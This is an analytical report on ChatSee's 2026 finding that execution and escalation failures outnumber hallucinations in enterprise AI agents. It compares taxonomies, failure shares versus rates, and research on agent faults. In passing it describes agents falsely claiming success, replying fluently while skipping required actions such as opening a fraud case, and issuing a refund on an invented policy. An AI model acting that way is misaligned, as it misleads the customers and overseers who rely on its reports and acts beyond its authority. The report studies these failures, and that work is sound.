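# ChatSee's finding that execution and escalation failures outnumber hallucinations in enterprise AI

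## What ChatSee reported and what its terms mean

*The State of Enterprise AI Failures: 2026* reports on how AI systems go wrong inside companies. ChatSee, a San Francisco startup that sells software for monitoring such systems, announced the findings on July 29, 2026, in a press release titled *New Research Finds Enterprise AI Failures Are Shifting Beyond Hallucinations* (2026). The main finding is that hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported claims stated as fact, made up less than 10% of the more than 10,000 failures from 2023 to 2026 that ChatSee had collected. Breakdowns in resolving a case or passing it to a person made up 31.1%.

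Many companies started with chatbots, which answer questions, and have since begun to deploy AI agents, which also take actions such as changing an order, labeling a transaction or blocking a card. A chatbot typically fails by giving a wrong answer, but an agent can also fail by leaving a task undone, even if everything it says is true. If ChatSee's figures are representative, such failures are much more common than hallucinations.

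### A customer with a suspicious payment

Sekhar Sarukkai, ChatSee's chief executive, illustrates the finding with a bank customer who reports suspicious activity, gets a polite reply and never reaches a person. In an invented version of this case, the customer finds a $900 card payment to an unfamiliar shop and reports it in the chat window of the bank's app.

The reply comes from an AI agent, a system in which a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) uses other software, called tools, to take actions as well as writing answers. The bank might supply one tool that lists recent payments, one that freezes a card and one that opens a case with the fraud team. Without tools, the model could only explain to the customer how to get these things done.

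While the agent works, the bank can keep a trace, which is a record, in order, of the agent's messages, tool calls and results. Here the trace might contain the customer's message, a request for recent payments, the list of payments, a polite reply and the end of the chat. Anyone who read only the reply would find nothing wrong, but the trace is missing the call that should have opened a fraud case.

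The conversation could also go wrong in other ways. If the agent says the bank refunds every disputed payment within a day, and the bank has no such rule, that is a hallucination. Researchers define that term differently, which affects how many hallucinations they count. An execution failure is an action that is wrong, missing or incomplete, such as freezing the wrong card, or freezing the right one but skipping the fraud case. A resolution failure is a case that ends without solving the customer's problem. Escalation means handing a case from an AI system to a person, so an escalation failure is a handover that should have happened but didn't, or that came too late to help.

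These labels overlap. Hallucination and execution failure describe something the agent did, while resolution failure describes how the case ended. Suppose the tool for opening fraud cases returns an error, the agent tells the customer that the fraud team will call tomorrow, and the chat closes. The action failed, the statement was false, nobody at the bank knows about the payment, and the customer is still out $900. A reviewer could reasonably give this trace any of the four labels. Sorting 10,000 traces requires a failure taxonomy, which is a set of defined categories for failures, and a rule for cases that fit more than one category.

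### The public figures

ChatSee's taxonomy has more than 150 categories across seven stages of an agent's lifecycle. The failures come from ten sectors, which the company's homepage, *AI Runtime Feedback for Enterprise AI Systems*, describes as "10+ industries". In June, SiliconANGLE's *ChatSee raises $6.5M to build ‘failure memory’ for enterprise AI agents* (2026), which draws on an interview with Sarukkai, had given an exact count of 157 categories and listed scoping, reasoning and execution among the phases they cover. With 10,000 failures in 157 categories, the average category would hold about 64.

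ChatSee also groups the categories into families, the largest of which is resolution and escalation, according to Ellison (2026) in *Enterprise AI Failure Modes Have Shifted. Hallucinations Are No Longer the Problem*. (Ellison writes for the news site Forkast, which describes the byline as one of its "minds", apparently an AI persona.) In a collection of exactly 10,000 failures, the family's 31.1% share would be 3,110, more than three times the number of hallucinations, which would be under 1,000.

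It also leaves more than 5,890 failures, nearly three-fifths of the total, in neither group. Ellison mentions agents that call the wrong tool, misread company policy, or make bad decisions because data was missing or corrupted. So hallucinations are a small share of the failures ChatSee collected, but the largest family is well short of a majority.

The remaining figure is a 62% rise in execution and action-related failures, which ChatSee measures from a baseline in the second quarter of 2024. This means there are now 162 such failures for every 100 then, not that they make up 62% of all failures. The rise could reflect agents becoming worse at acting or companies giving them more to do, and the figure doesn't distinguish between the two.

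The homepage gives a better feel for what the categories contain. ChatSee distinguishes three types of agent there, and pairs each with sample failures and a question for judging its work:

| Type of agent | What it does | Sample failures | Question to ask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decisioning | Approves, denies, ranks or routes | Malformed data; a label outside the permitted list; decisions that differ by region | Was the outcome correct and consistent, given the input and the policy? |
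| Interaction | Holds a conversation over several turns | Loss of earlier context at an input limit; drift in tone; late escalation | Was the conversation accurate, aware of context and complete? |
| Workflow | Triggers updates, transactions and other system actions | Missing or failed steps; agents stuck waiting on each other; data in an unexpected format | Did the intended actions happen, correctly and completely? |

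For the decisioning agent, ChatSee gives a mock-up in which three $340 payments arrive from the European Union. The agent approves the first, denies the second and approves the third. It has treated identical customers differently, without making up a fact or failing to call a tool. No alert goes off because no software error occurs, and nobody would notice the inconsistency by reviewing one decision at a time.

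The sample codes also show that failures can be hard to sort. ChatSee codes delayed escalation as POL-24 and missing or failed workflow steps as EXE-23. If the letters stand for policy and execution, which seems likely, ChatSee places at least one kind of escalation failure under policy. An outsider might draw the boundary of the 31.1% family differently, and the bank customer's case could plausibly fall on either side.

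### Who ChatSee is and what it sells

ChatSee's product, Guardian Agent, monitors a company's other agents, including those the company built itself and those that come with products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot or Salesforce Agentforce. It collects traces, looks for policy violations and odd behavior, sorts what it finds into the taxonomy, and feeds corrections back to the agents. Gartner, the technology research firm, calls this class of product "Guardian Agents" and included ChatSee in a February 2026 guide to the market. Gartner attaches a notice that it does not endorse any of the companies it covers.

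Sarukkai stresses memory most. Many of the agents he described to SiliconANGLE do routine work in online retail and finance, such as checking catalogs, setting prices and assigning the merchant codes that record what kind of business took a card payment. If an agent gets a merchant code slightly wrong, the error spreads to other systems that rely on the code. A person eventually spots and corrects it, but in many companies the correction would stop there, and a different agent would make the same mistake the following week. ChatSee wants agents to share corrections. If a correction is critical, or if similar ones accumulate, its software writes it to a central record that other agents can consult.

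ChatSee, a young company, announced a $6.5 million seed round on June 12, 2026, in *ChatSee.ai Raises $6.5M led by True Ventures to Tackle the Growing Problem* (2026). True Ventures led the round, and First Rays Venture Partners and Seven Hills Ventures also took part. Sarukkai had earlier co-founded three companies that were acquired: Skyhigh Networks (by McAfee), Securent (by Cisco) and Confluent Software (by Oracle). His co-founder at ChatSee, Sanjay Agrawal, has a background in research and engineering on large distributed systems.

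In *Why We Invested in ChatSee*, Puneet Agarwal, a partner at True Ventures, puts the optimistic end of reported error rates for agents at 2% to 5%, without giving a source. He points out that a system can be available 99.999% of the time and still be wrong one time in twenty. That availability allows about five minutes of downtime a year, which most companies would consider excellent. But at those error rates, an agent that handled 10,000 cases a day would get 200 to 500 of them wrong, and a dashboard that tracks downtime wouldn't show those errors.

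ChatSee has a financial stake in this conclusion because it sells monitoring, which seems the more fitting remedy if most failures arise in the steps around the model. If most were hallucinations, the obvious remedy would be a better model, which a customer would buy from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. ChatSee makes the same argument in its homepage banner: "The AI Gap is no longer about model quality."

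When SiliconANGLE described the product in June, nearly seven weeks before the July announcement, it was already based on more than 10,000 collected failures, and ChatSee already presented its categories as a way to look beyond hallucinations. The July report very probably uses the same collection or a slightly larger version. ChatSee therefore made the taxonomy part of its product first, rather than measuring how common hallucinations are and then building a business on the answer. The report also helps ChatSee find customers. Companies get the full version by filling in a request form, and ChatSee offers a free failure analysis to organizations that let it examine their agents' interactions.

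ChatSee had the most to gain from the results, and it chose what data to collect and how to label it. That doesn't make the numbers wrong. A company that monitors agents is well placed to notice failures that leave no error message, and few academic researchers can see inside a bank's systems.

### The TAG review

TAG Infosphere, a New York research and advisory firm that specializes in cybersecurity, reviewed the report. ChatSee offers the review on its homepage, where it labels the review "independent" and quotes Edward Amoroso, TAG's chief executive and a former head of information security at AT&T. Amoroso writes that AI failure in companies is turning into "a multidimensional systems problem" that goes beyond the accuracy of models.

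That sentence endorses ChatSee's interpretation but is not evidence that the counts are right. To check the counts, a reviewer would have people who had not seen ChatSee's labels sort a sample of the 10,000 failures again, then report how often the two sets of labels matched.

The word "independent" also needs qualification. Amoroso had already praised ChatSee in its June funding announcement, naming it among the platforms "helping organizations observe and improve AI behavior over time." TAG has written a separate report on ChatSee's platform, which ChatSee also distributes through a form. TAG regularly does business with technology vendors. The software company Rescana, for example, joined a TAG program for "Community Member" vendors, whose products TAG highlights in its research portal. TAG Infosphere's *TAG Welcomes WireX Systems, a Leading Cybersecurity Innovator* (2024) describes TAG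 as a leader in connecting organizations with security providers.

It is unclear whether ChatSee commissioned or paid for the review, or whether ChatSee belongs to either TAG program. The review may be sincere, but Amoroso had publicly favored ChatSee before the report came out, so his agreement with the report is little extra evidence for its findings.

### Sarukkai's argument

Sarukkai's first reason for watching agents after launch is that they are not deterministic, meaning that the same request can lead to different behavior on different occasions. He told SiliconANGLE that companies "cannot test their way out of failures." The bank could rehearse the suspicious-payment conversation a hundred times before launch, and a customer could still phrase the complaint in a new way that leads the agent to do something no rehearsal had covered.

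He then argues that these failures are easy to miss. Conventional monitoring looks for crashes, timeouts and error codes, and the bank customer's chat produces none of them. A hallucination check would also pass it, because the reply contains no false statement. Observability tools, which record what software does so that engineers can inspect it, would store the whole trace without flagging a fault. In the June funding announcement, Sarukkai says that observability shows what happened, "but not whether the behavior was actually correct." The trace doesn't include the bank's policy of sending reports of suspicious activity to a person, and a reader has to know that policy to see the failure.

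Finally, Sarukkai says that agent failures look chaotic but fall into repeating patterns. If they do, a company can record each failure with its context and fix and use the record to prevent similar ones, which is what ChatSee's product is meant to do.

The point about quiet failures is the best of these, and it can be made without statistics. One customer who gets a polite reply but no fraud case is enough to show that a bank can check every sentence its agent writes and still miss something serious. ChatSee needs its percentages to show how often this happens.

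The point about testing is weaker, partly because it conflicts with the claim about patterns. If a failure repeats in a recognizable form, a test can catch it. The bank knows that reports of suspicious activity must reach a person, so its engineers could write fifty versions of the complaint, run each one several times, and check every trace for the call that opens a fraud case. These tests would not catch every lapse, but they would catch an agent that regularly fails to make that call. ChatSee seems to accept this, since its homepage lists "Regression Harness Alignment" among the product's functions, and a regression harness is a set of tests that developers rerun whenever they change something. Amoroso's version of the claim, in the same June announcement, is that static testing "alone is insufficient", which is much easier to defend.

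The last step, from recording failures to preventing them, has the least support. Neither the funding announcement nor the SiliconANGLE interview includes a before-and-after figure, though the idea sounds reasonable, and people who run call centers or hospitals have long kept incident logs for the same purpose. Good evidence would compare how often a company's agents skipped a required escalation on similar cases before and after the correction went into the shared memory. It would also have to count the cases that agents passed to staff unnecessarily, because a bank can eliminate missed escalations by sending every customer to a person.

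## What ChatSee's percentages can and cannot show

Both of ChatSee's headline percentages are failure shares, meaning the percentage of all collected failures that fall in one category. A bank deciding whether to deploy an agent would probably rather know the failure rate, which is the number of failures divided by the number of tasks attempted.

### Share and rate

The gap between 31.1% and under 10%, more than three to one, is a gap between shares. Turning either share into a rate takes one more number, the overall failure rate:

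hallucination rate = hallucination share × overall failure rate

Suppose the 10,000 failures came from a million tasks. The systems would have failed 1% of the time, and fewer than one task in 1,000 would have been classed as a hallucination. If the same failures came from 50,000 tasks, the systems would have failed 20% of the time, and close to one task in 50 could have been classed as a hallucination. ChatSee's percentages would be the same in both cases.

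Hallucinations can make up a smaller share of failures even as they become more common. For example, an agent might handle 100,000 tasks a year. In its first year it only answers questions and fails 2,000 times, and 600 of those failures (30%) are hallucinations. In the second year the company also lets it issue refunds and change orders. It now fails 8,000 times, and 720 of those failures (9%) are hallucinations, 120 more than before. Ellison treats the low share in ChatSee's findings as a sign that current models have largely fixed the accuracy problem, and advises companies to move their budgets accordingly. Models may well hallucinate less than they did in 2023, but showing that requires a rate, such as hallucinations per task.

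The budget advice also depends on what each failure costs. If an unresolved case costs a company $20 and a hallucination costs $200 (these figures are also invented), then 900 hallucinations cost almost three times as much as 3,110 unresolved cases.

*Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) does report how many tasks were attempted, so its failure rates can be calculated. A language model operated a real business application through 25 tasks, with and without a layer of software that checks permissions, validates inputs and asks the user to confirm risky actions. The model completed 23 tasks with the layer and 17 without it, so the failure rates were 8% and 32%. Sohail and Haider were testing their own design on a small number of tasks, which they chose to provoke seven kinds of failure, so 32% isn't an everyday rate. But rates can show a difference that a list of failures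 would hide. If half the failures in each condition had been wrong tool calls, those calls would have made up 50% of the list both times, while causing 4% of tasks to fail with the layer and 16% without it.

The public summaries give no share for execution failures alone. If these failures form a single family in the taxonomy, their share must be below the 31.1% for resolution and escalation, the largest family. With no minimum given, the share could be 25% or 5%, so the public figures don't establish that execution failures alone outnumber hallucinations. Ellison writes that execution and escalation breakdowns "dominate". That is safe to say if it means that the two combined outnumber hallucinations, but whether they make up a majority of all failures is unknown.

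Counting companies instead of failures gives another ranking. Sinch, which sells customer-messaging software, surveyed 2,527 senior decision makers in ten countries, according to UC Today's *New Sinch Data Reveals 74% of Enterprises Have Rolled Back AI Agents*. Among organizations that had rolled back a live agent, the most common reason was exposure of personal data, which 31% cited. Hallucinations and brand risk came second, according to CXM's *Most Enterprises Have Had to Pull a Live AI Agent Offline*. This is consistent with ChatSee's finding, because a company might tolerate thousands of unresolved chats and then shut its agent down after one leak, and the survey would record only the leak.

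Sinch's main number, 74%, has also been reported with two different denominators. CXM reports it as a percentage of organizations that had shipped an agent, and UC Today as a percentage of all enterprises. If, say, 70% of the respondents' organizations had shipped one, CXM's version would mean about 1,300 respondents and UC Today's about 1,870.

### The 62% rise

ChatSee's other figure, the 62% rise in execution and action-related failures since the second quarter of 2024, could describe a share, a count or a rate.

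If the 62% increase is in execution failures' share of the collection, that share might have gone from 12.5% to 20.25% (12.5 × 1.62). That is a rise of 7.75 percentage points, which sounds much smaller than 62%.

If the reported increase is in the number of execution failures, their share of all failures could still have fallen. Suppose ChatSee collected 500 failures in the baseline quarter, including 100 execution failures, and 1,620 in a recent quarter, including 162 execution failures. The number of execution failures would have risen by 62%, while their share fell from 20% to 10%. A young monitoring company that signs up more customers will collect more failures of every kind, even if the agents stay the same.

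A rate would be the most useful of the three. If execution failures had risen from 100 per 10,000 tasks in 2024 to 162 now, agents would be getting worse at the work companies give them. But if the count rose from 100 to 162 while the number of tasks rose from 10,000 to 50,000, the rate fell from 1% to about 0.3%.

Ellison writes that these failures "have risen 62%", which literally means that their number rose. But ChatSee's other percentages are shares, and a rising share would better fit its headline about failures "shifting". Based on the public text, a count is slightly more likely, but either is possible.

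The size of the increase also depends on the baseline quarter. ChatSee's collection goes back to 2023, so the company could have chosen an earlier quarter, and the public summaries don't explain why it chose this one. If, for example, there were 130 execution failures in the first quarter of 2024, 100 in the second and 162 in the latest, the increase would be 62% from the second quarter but only 25% from the first.

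The baseline counts may also be small. The 10,000 failures average about 700 a quarter from the start of 2023 to the middle of 2026, and the early quarters probably had fewer. If the baseline quarter had 50 execution failures, 31 more would be a 62% rise.

### A change in the mix of sources

The sources of the collection have probably changed since 2023, and that alone can move every share. Suppose ChatSee drew on only two sources, chat logs and agent traces, with the invented percentages below:

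| Source of the failures | Hallucinations | Execution failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat logs only | 40% | 10% |
| Agent traces only | 5% | 50% |
| Early mix: 80% chat logs, 20% agent traces | 33% | 18% |
| Later mix: 20% chat logs, 80% agent traces | 12% | 42% |

Although neither source has changed, the hallucination share falls from 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5% = 33% to 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12%. Execution failures rise from 18% to 42%, a 133% increase that is more than twice the one ChatSee reported.

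The overall share of failures that are hallucinations can fall even when that share rises in both chat logs and agent traces. If hallucinations grew to 45% of the failures in chat logs and 7% of those in agent traces, they would make up 14.6% of the later mix, less than half of the early 33%.

ChatSee includes this explanation in the full headline of its press release, which links the shift to companies' move from chatbots to agents. Companies are making that move, and those that do should expect their failures to change too. But for a company that still runs only a chatbot, the relevant row is the chat-log one, where hallucinations are 40% throughout.

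ChatSee could distinguish the two effects by publishing separate shares for chatbots and agents, or by weighting the sources equally in both periods. With equal weights, the hallucination share in the example is 22.5% in both periods.

The collection also depends on which failures ChatSee's software detects. Someone who knows the bank's policy can spot a missing tool call in a trace, but spotting a false statement requires knowing the truth about whatever the agent said. If the software detected 90% of resolution and escalation failures but only 30% of hallucinations, the three-to-one gap would almost disappear. In that case, 3,110 collected failures of the first kind would represent about 3,460 real ones, and 1,000 collected hallucinations would represent about 3,330.

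Only a large difference in detection rates would do that, though. If 80% of resolution and escalation failures were detected but only 60% of hallucinations, the failures would still lead by more than two to one. Resolution and escalation failures could also be the ones undercounted, since a customer who gives up quietly leaves little evidence.

### Where a hallucination ends and an execution failure begins

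Suppose a bank's AI agent tells a customer that the bank refunds any overdraft fee on request, though the bank has no such rule. The agent then issues the refund through the payment tool. It has made a false statement and taken a wrong action, and the customer, happy with the refund, won't report either.

A reviewer who classifies failures by their first cause would call this a hallucination, because the payment followed from the invented rule. One who classifies them by their final effect would call it an execution failure, because the harm was money leaving the bank. A third could apply both labels. A hypothetical set of 100 failures can illustrate how much the choice matters. It contains 9 false statements that led to no action, 21 cases like the refund, 30 wrong actions with no false statement behind them, and 40 failures of other kinds.

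| Coding rule | Hallucinations | Execution failures | Other | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First cause | 30% | 30% | 40% | 100% |
| Final effect | 9% | 51% | 40% | 100% |
| Several labels | 30% | 51% | 40% | 121% |

Using different classification rules on the same 100 events, one reviewer could report that hallucinations are under 10% of failures, and another that they are as common as execution failures. It is unclear which rule ChatSee uses. The name of its largest family of failures refers to how a case ends, which suggests that ChatSee classifies at least some failures by their final effect. If an invented policy leaves a customer's problem unsolved and ChatSee files the case under resolution, the case counts toward the 31.1% and not as a hallucination.

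Researchers also disagree about what a hallucination is. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a much broader definition than ChatSee seems to. It presents a benchmark, or standard test set, for finding the step at which an agent's run first went wrong. Liu, Yang and colleagues gave questions from eight existing datasets to seven kinds of agent, kept 693 runs, and classed 443 of them as hallucinated.

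A run counts as hallucinated if its result differs from the known correct one. The responsible step is the earliest one that, if corrected, would have led to the right result when the later steps were run again. This method codes each failure by its first cause, so it would attribute the refund to the invented refund rule.

The definition also covers runs in which the agent invented nothing. Of the 443 hallucinated runs, 103 are tool-use errors:

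- 36 calls with wrong arguments, which are the details an agent passes to a tool, such as an account number
- 32 missing calls
- 23 unnecessary calls
- 12 conflicts between calls that the agent made in parallel

ChatSee would presumably file most of these under execution. Another 45 of the 443 are math mistakes, and 73 come from incorrect messages from users. These numbers don't measure how common each error is, because Liu and colleagues deliberately balanced the categories.

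Under AgentHallu's definition, the failure to open the bank customer's fraud case could count as a hallucination, as long as the agent's reply looked like a finished answer. If the chat had broken off, AgentHallu would exclude it, because the benchmark omits runs that stopped without a response that completed the task. AgentHallu therefore counts some failures as hallucinations that ChatSee probably doesn't, and omits some that ChatSee would call resolution failures. If 2,000 of ChatSee's 10,000 failures were tool-use errors that ended in a plausible answer, AgentHallu's definition would raise the hallucination share from just under 10% to just under 30%.

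The broad use of "hallucination" has spread to writing about business software. Sohail and Haider write that models may "hallucinate arguments", and that their system sometimes "hallucinated success" when it ran without safety layers. Yet they agree with ChatSee about the remedy, calling unsafe AI operation "primarily an execution architecture problem rather than a model-quality problem."

The narrow definition is more practical for someone choosing a safeguard, because a fact-checker can catch an invented refund rule but not a missing tool call. The argument for the broad definition is that both kinds of error can have the same cause. A model that lacks an account number may make up a plausible one, much as it makes up a rule, and a better model would probably do less of both.

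A low hallucination share doesn't prove ChatSee's slogan that the AI gap is no longer about model quality. An agent that picks the wrong tool has also made a model error, whichever category the error goes into, so better models might still help. Sohail and Haider's experiment is better evidence for ChatSee's view, because they changed the software around the model and the number of completed tasks rose from 17 to 23. A fuller test would also try a stronger model with the original software and compare the two gains.

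Even people who share a definition sort failures differently. Ten graduate-level annotators with AI expertise labeled AgentHallu's runs with access to the correct answers. Before settling their disagreements by discussion, they agreed in 98.9% of cases on whether a run was hallucinated, but in only 81.9% on the category and 77.9% on the responsible step. These runs were harder than average, since Liu and colleagues had removed those on which four language models all gave the same verdict. But the annotators had only five main categories, while ChatSee has more than 150. If ChatSee's labelers disagreed about 18% of its 10,000 failures, 1,800 labels would be in dispute, which is more than the number of failures in the hallucination category.

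Language models did much worse at the same task. The best of the 13 that Liu and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the responsible step in 41.1% of the runs with hallucinations. On tool-use errors, the five proprietary models averaged 11.6%, compared with 7.2% for random guessing. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are probably better. It is unclear whether people or software sorted ChatSee's failures. If software did, the first thing to check would be its accuracy on tool errors.

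### What a broad collection is good for

A collection of failures can reveal kinds of failure that nobody had thought to look for, even if it can't measure how often they happen. Drug regulators rely on doctors' reports of side effects for the same reason. The reports can't show how common a side effect is, because they don't reliably count the patients who took the drug without trouble, but they have exposed dangers that clinical trials missed.

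Accuracy tests, which check replies to questions with known answers, would miss failures like the bank customer's. Finding such failures requires records of what happened to real customers, which ChatSee has.

The collection's size helps reveal rare kinds of failure, though it doesn't supply the missing denominator. If one kind accounts for one in 1,000 failures, a random sample of 100 failures has about a 10% chance of including it, while a random sample of 10,000 is almost certain to. ChatSee's collection isn't a random sample, so it could still miss kinds of failure that its customers' agents never produce, but it should include many rare ones.

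Sohail and Haider found one such kind of failure with only 25 tasks. With their safety layer off, the model twice changed the wrong record. The user had permission to make the change and the request was in the correct format, so the application's checks let it through. Two cases are far too few to estimate how often this happens in other companies, but they show that permission checks can't catch it and that the agent should ask which record the user means when two look alike.

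A bank could use ChatSee's categories in the same way, as a checklist for its own agent. It could draw 1,000 chats at random, including successful ones, and have staff check each against the list. If 12 customers should have reached a person and didn't, the bank's rate of missed escalations is 1.2%, which it can measure again after a fix.

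## Failure records from research papers and from GitHub

Outsiders can't check how ChatSee sorted its 10,000 failures, because the records are private. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) applies the same taxonomy to two sets of public records, 397 failures described in research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, the website where programmers share code and report bugs. Planning, reasoning and knowledge failures make up a much larger share of the set from papers, while most of the GitHub failures arose when an agent tried to act. Of the two sets, only the GitHub failures look somewhat like ChatSee's collection.

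### How the researchers collected the failures

Li and colleagues searched GitHub for phrases such as "agentic workflow" together with terms such as "error", "timeout", "wrong tool" and "crash". The searches returned about 7,000 hits, covering 5,313 different issues (reports of a problem) and pull requests (proposed changes to the code). Text matching cut these to 1,109. Removing duplicates, ordinary software bugs and items with too little detail left 995, and 467 of those contained a usable failure.

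One issue can describe several failures. A developer might report that an agent edited the wrong file, then add in a comment that its second attempt crashed. A language model that had not seen the taxonomy therefore split the items into 3,654 single-fault steps, and the researchers checked the boundaries by hand. They kept 1,196 failures from 229 GitHub repositories (code projects). Splitting greatly increased the total because 301 of the 467 items contained more than one failure, and those items account for 1,030 of the 1,196.

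In mid-2025, Li and colleagues searched for papers on agents from the previous five years. They excluded papers about the risks of models used without tools or a workflow. This rule is reasonable for a study of agents, but it leaves out much of the research on hallucination, which tests models on plain questions.

They built the taxonomy from the papers, then tried it on GitHub and added a type only when several records showed a mechanism it lacked. The finished version has 65 types in 16 families. Besides a type, each GitHub failure has three labels:

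- who or what was responsible: the agent, its surroundings, or both
- the stage at which the work went wrong, from the model's training through goal interpretation, planning and execution to the final answer
- the capability involved: perception, learning, reasoning, action, self-regulation, or interaction with people

Coders assign each failure to the stage where the fault began. If an agent misunderstands the goal and so gives a wrong answer, they assign the failure to goal interpretation, even though the user sees only the answer. This resembles AgentHallu's first-cause rule.

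### Different failures in papers and on GitHub

The largest single type on GitHub is a failure of an outside tool or its API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another. It is rare in the papers:

| Failures | Share in papers | Share on GitHub |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type: outside tool or API failed | 2.8% | 26.3% |
| Type: agent misused a tool | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| Type: planning failure | 8.1% | 0.7% |
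| Stage: execution | 30.7% | 77.3% |
| Capability: action | 17.4% | 65.5% |
| Capability: reasoning | 27.7% | 10.8% |
| Capability: self-regulation | 12.6% | 11.6% |

The contrast doesn't come from a few unusual projects. When Li and colleagues left out the ten largest repositories, or capped how many failures each could contribute, the gap in the execution stage stayed between 43 and 47 percentage points. It was also about 47 points when they kept only the 22 papers that reported experiments on language-model agents.

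But a stable difference between two sets of records may not reflect a difference between the agents themselves. A failed API call usually produces an error message, which a developer can paste into an issue. A poor plan produces no such message, and the developer may reword the request and try again. Researchers often test agents in environments where the tools work, because an outage would spoil the experiment. The search terms probably contributed too, since searching for "timeout" or "crash" is more likely to turn up broken tools than bad reasoning. Li and colleagues warn that their checks "cannot distinguish an unreported failure from an absent failure", and they don't treat either set of shares as an estimate of how often agents fail in practice.

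### Differences within GitHub

The types of failure recorded on GitHub also vary by project. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) covers bugs that arise where a language model meets its harness, the software that runs it. Crashes made up 37 of the 47 bugs in LangChain, a library for building agents, but only 2% of those in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Silent errors were the most common symptom overall, with 108 cases, 56 of them in Codex.

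Silent errors are hard to spot because the agent's reply is fluent and internally consistent. Comparing the steps the agent describes with the record of its tool calls can catch them. These cases support Sarukkai's point about quiet failures. They also suggest that a collection from deployed agents, such as ChatSee's, should contain more silent errors and fewer crashes than one from developers still building agents.

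Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, also used GitHub but got a rather different ranking. They sampled 385 faults from 13,602 issues and pull requests in 40 agent projects and sorted them into 34 types. The largest group was infrastructure, with 155 faults, including software packages that wouldn't install. Reasoning and control had 86 faults, and tools and outside services had 62. Only 11 faults concerned the tool call itself, whereas tool misuse and failed outside tools together make up 41% of Li and colleagues' GitHub records.

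The choice of projects is probably part of the explanation. Of the 385 faults, 234 came from frameworks, which other developers install and build on, so installation problems are bound to be common. A bank that has run the same agent for six months would see few such problems.

Shah and colleagues then surveyed 145 people who build agents. Respondents rated the fault types 3.97 out of 5 for relevance on average, and 122 said the taxonomy broadly reflected their experience. This is mild support, because some respondents contributed to the same projects, and a relevant fault may still be rare.

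One respondent commented that many failures were "cases where the LLM output looks correct but is logically wrong." Another described workflows that got stuck waiting for a person's approval because the software never triggered the next step. Shah and colleagues accept that their taxonomy may need to represent human approval more explicitly.

The stuck approvals are close to ChatSee's largest family, resolution and escalation, but GitHub provides little evidence about it. Perception and interaction with people together account for only about 8% of failures in Li and colleagues' GitHub records. Developers use GitHub to report broken code, while a bank customer who never reached a person has no reason to open an issue there. The GitHub evidence is therefore relevant to ChatSee's claim about execution failures, but hardly relevant to the 31.1% figure for resolution and escalation.

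### Where hallucinations fit

None of the types that Li and colleagues discuss in their results is called hallucination. The nearest are failures to interpret what the agent perceives, to acquire knowledge and to represent knowledge:

| Type | Papers | GitHub |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perception interpretation | 34 | 12 |
| Knowledge acquisition | 21 | 29 |
| Knowledge representation | 15 | 12 |
| Total | 70 of 397 (17.6%) | 53 of 1,196 (4.4%) |

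By this rough count, hallucination-like failures make up four times as large a share of failures in the papers as on GitHub. The GitHub share is well below ChatSee's 10%, while the papers' share is above it. This is a real example of the effect illustrated earlier with an invented mix of chat logs and agent traces.

The three types are imperfect stand-ins for hallucination. An agent can misread a web page without making anything up, and some invented facts may be in other categories. Invented tool arguments are a bigger problem, because Li and colleagues code the failure as tool misuse when an agent makes up, say, an account number and passes it to a tool. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents on the APIs of business software, labels the same error "parameter_hallucination". Its hallucination labels also cover false claims of success, actions that don't appear in the trace, and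 tools that don't exist.

Adding all the tool misuse to the three types gives an upper limit for this count. The GitHub total rises from 53 to 231 (19.3%) and the papers' total from 70 to 81 (20.4%), so the difference between the sources almost disappears. The true number must be lower, because an agent that picks the wrong tool hasn't necessarily invented anything. If half the tool misuse on GitHub involved an invented argument, GitHub's share would be about 12%.

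The GitHub share could be from 4.4% to 19.3%, depending on how invented arguments are classified, and ChatSee's 10% threshold falls within that range. The ranking is more robust than the percentage, because outside tools and APIs failed in 315 of the GitHub records, more than the 231 in the broader count.

### One symptom with two causes

Li and colleagues held the agent responsible for 618 of the GitHub failures (51.7%) and its surroundings for 568 (47.5%), and classed the other ten as mixed. They separate responsibility from the symptom because the same symptom can need different repairs, and their example is easy to apply to the bank.

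The bank's agent calls a tool to open a fraud case, and the tool returns an error. In one version, the agent ignores an error message about a missing payment number and sends the same request five more times. Li and colleagues would attribute this to the agent and label it a failure of self-regulation. The engineers should limit retries and improve how the agent recovers from errors.

In the other version, the agent's request follows the instructions exactly but fails because the fraud team changed the tool overnight. This is a failure of the surroundings, in the action category. The engineers should track versions of the tool and test the connection after each change. In both versions, the customer gets the same polite reply and no fraud case is opened.

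A manager who wants to know how many customers the bank let down can count the two cases together, but an engineer needs to count them separately, because a large "resolution" category wouldn't show which repair to make. Nearly two-thirds of the GitHub failures were in both the execution stage and the action category. Of these, 61% came from the agent's surroundings and 39% from the agent itself.

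Li and colleagues also looked for repairs in a sample of 50 of these failures and found 17. Ten were for failures in the agent's surroundings, and developers had made all of these repairs outside the agent. The other seven were for failures in the agent itself. Developers had fixed four of these in the agent and three by changing the configuration, framework or documentation.

Seventeen repairs are too few to calculate a useful percentage, but they show why 51.7% isn't the share a better model would remove. A better model might also prevent some of the other 47.5%, for example by reading the error message from a changed tool and correcting its own request. The near-even split is therefore weak evidence for ChatSee's slogan about model quality.

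### How often two coders agree

All these counts depend on people choosing the same label for the same failure. Researchers usually measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. In the pilot, Li and colleagues got only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of borderline cases and different readings of the finer categories. They rewrote the definitions and boundary rules. Later, a second coder with 14 years of experience in computer science labeled a sample without seeing the earlier labels:

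| Sample | Responsibility | Type | Stage | Capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 GitHub failures | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 80 records from papers | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

These values are respectable for such a detailed scheme, but a kappa of 0.65 still means that two coders disagreed on nearly a third of failures. Given the GitHub shares above, they would choose the same type by chance about 11% of the time, so they agreed on 0.11 + 0.65 × 0.89, or about 69%.

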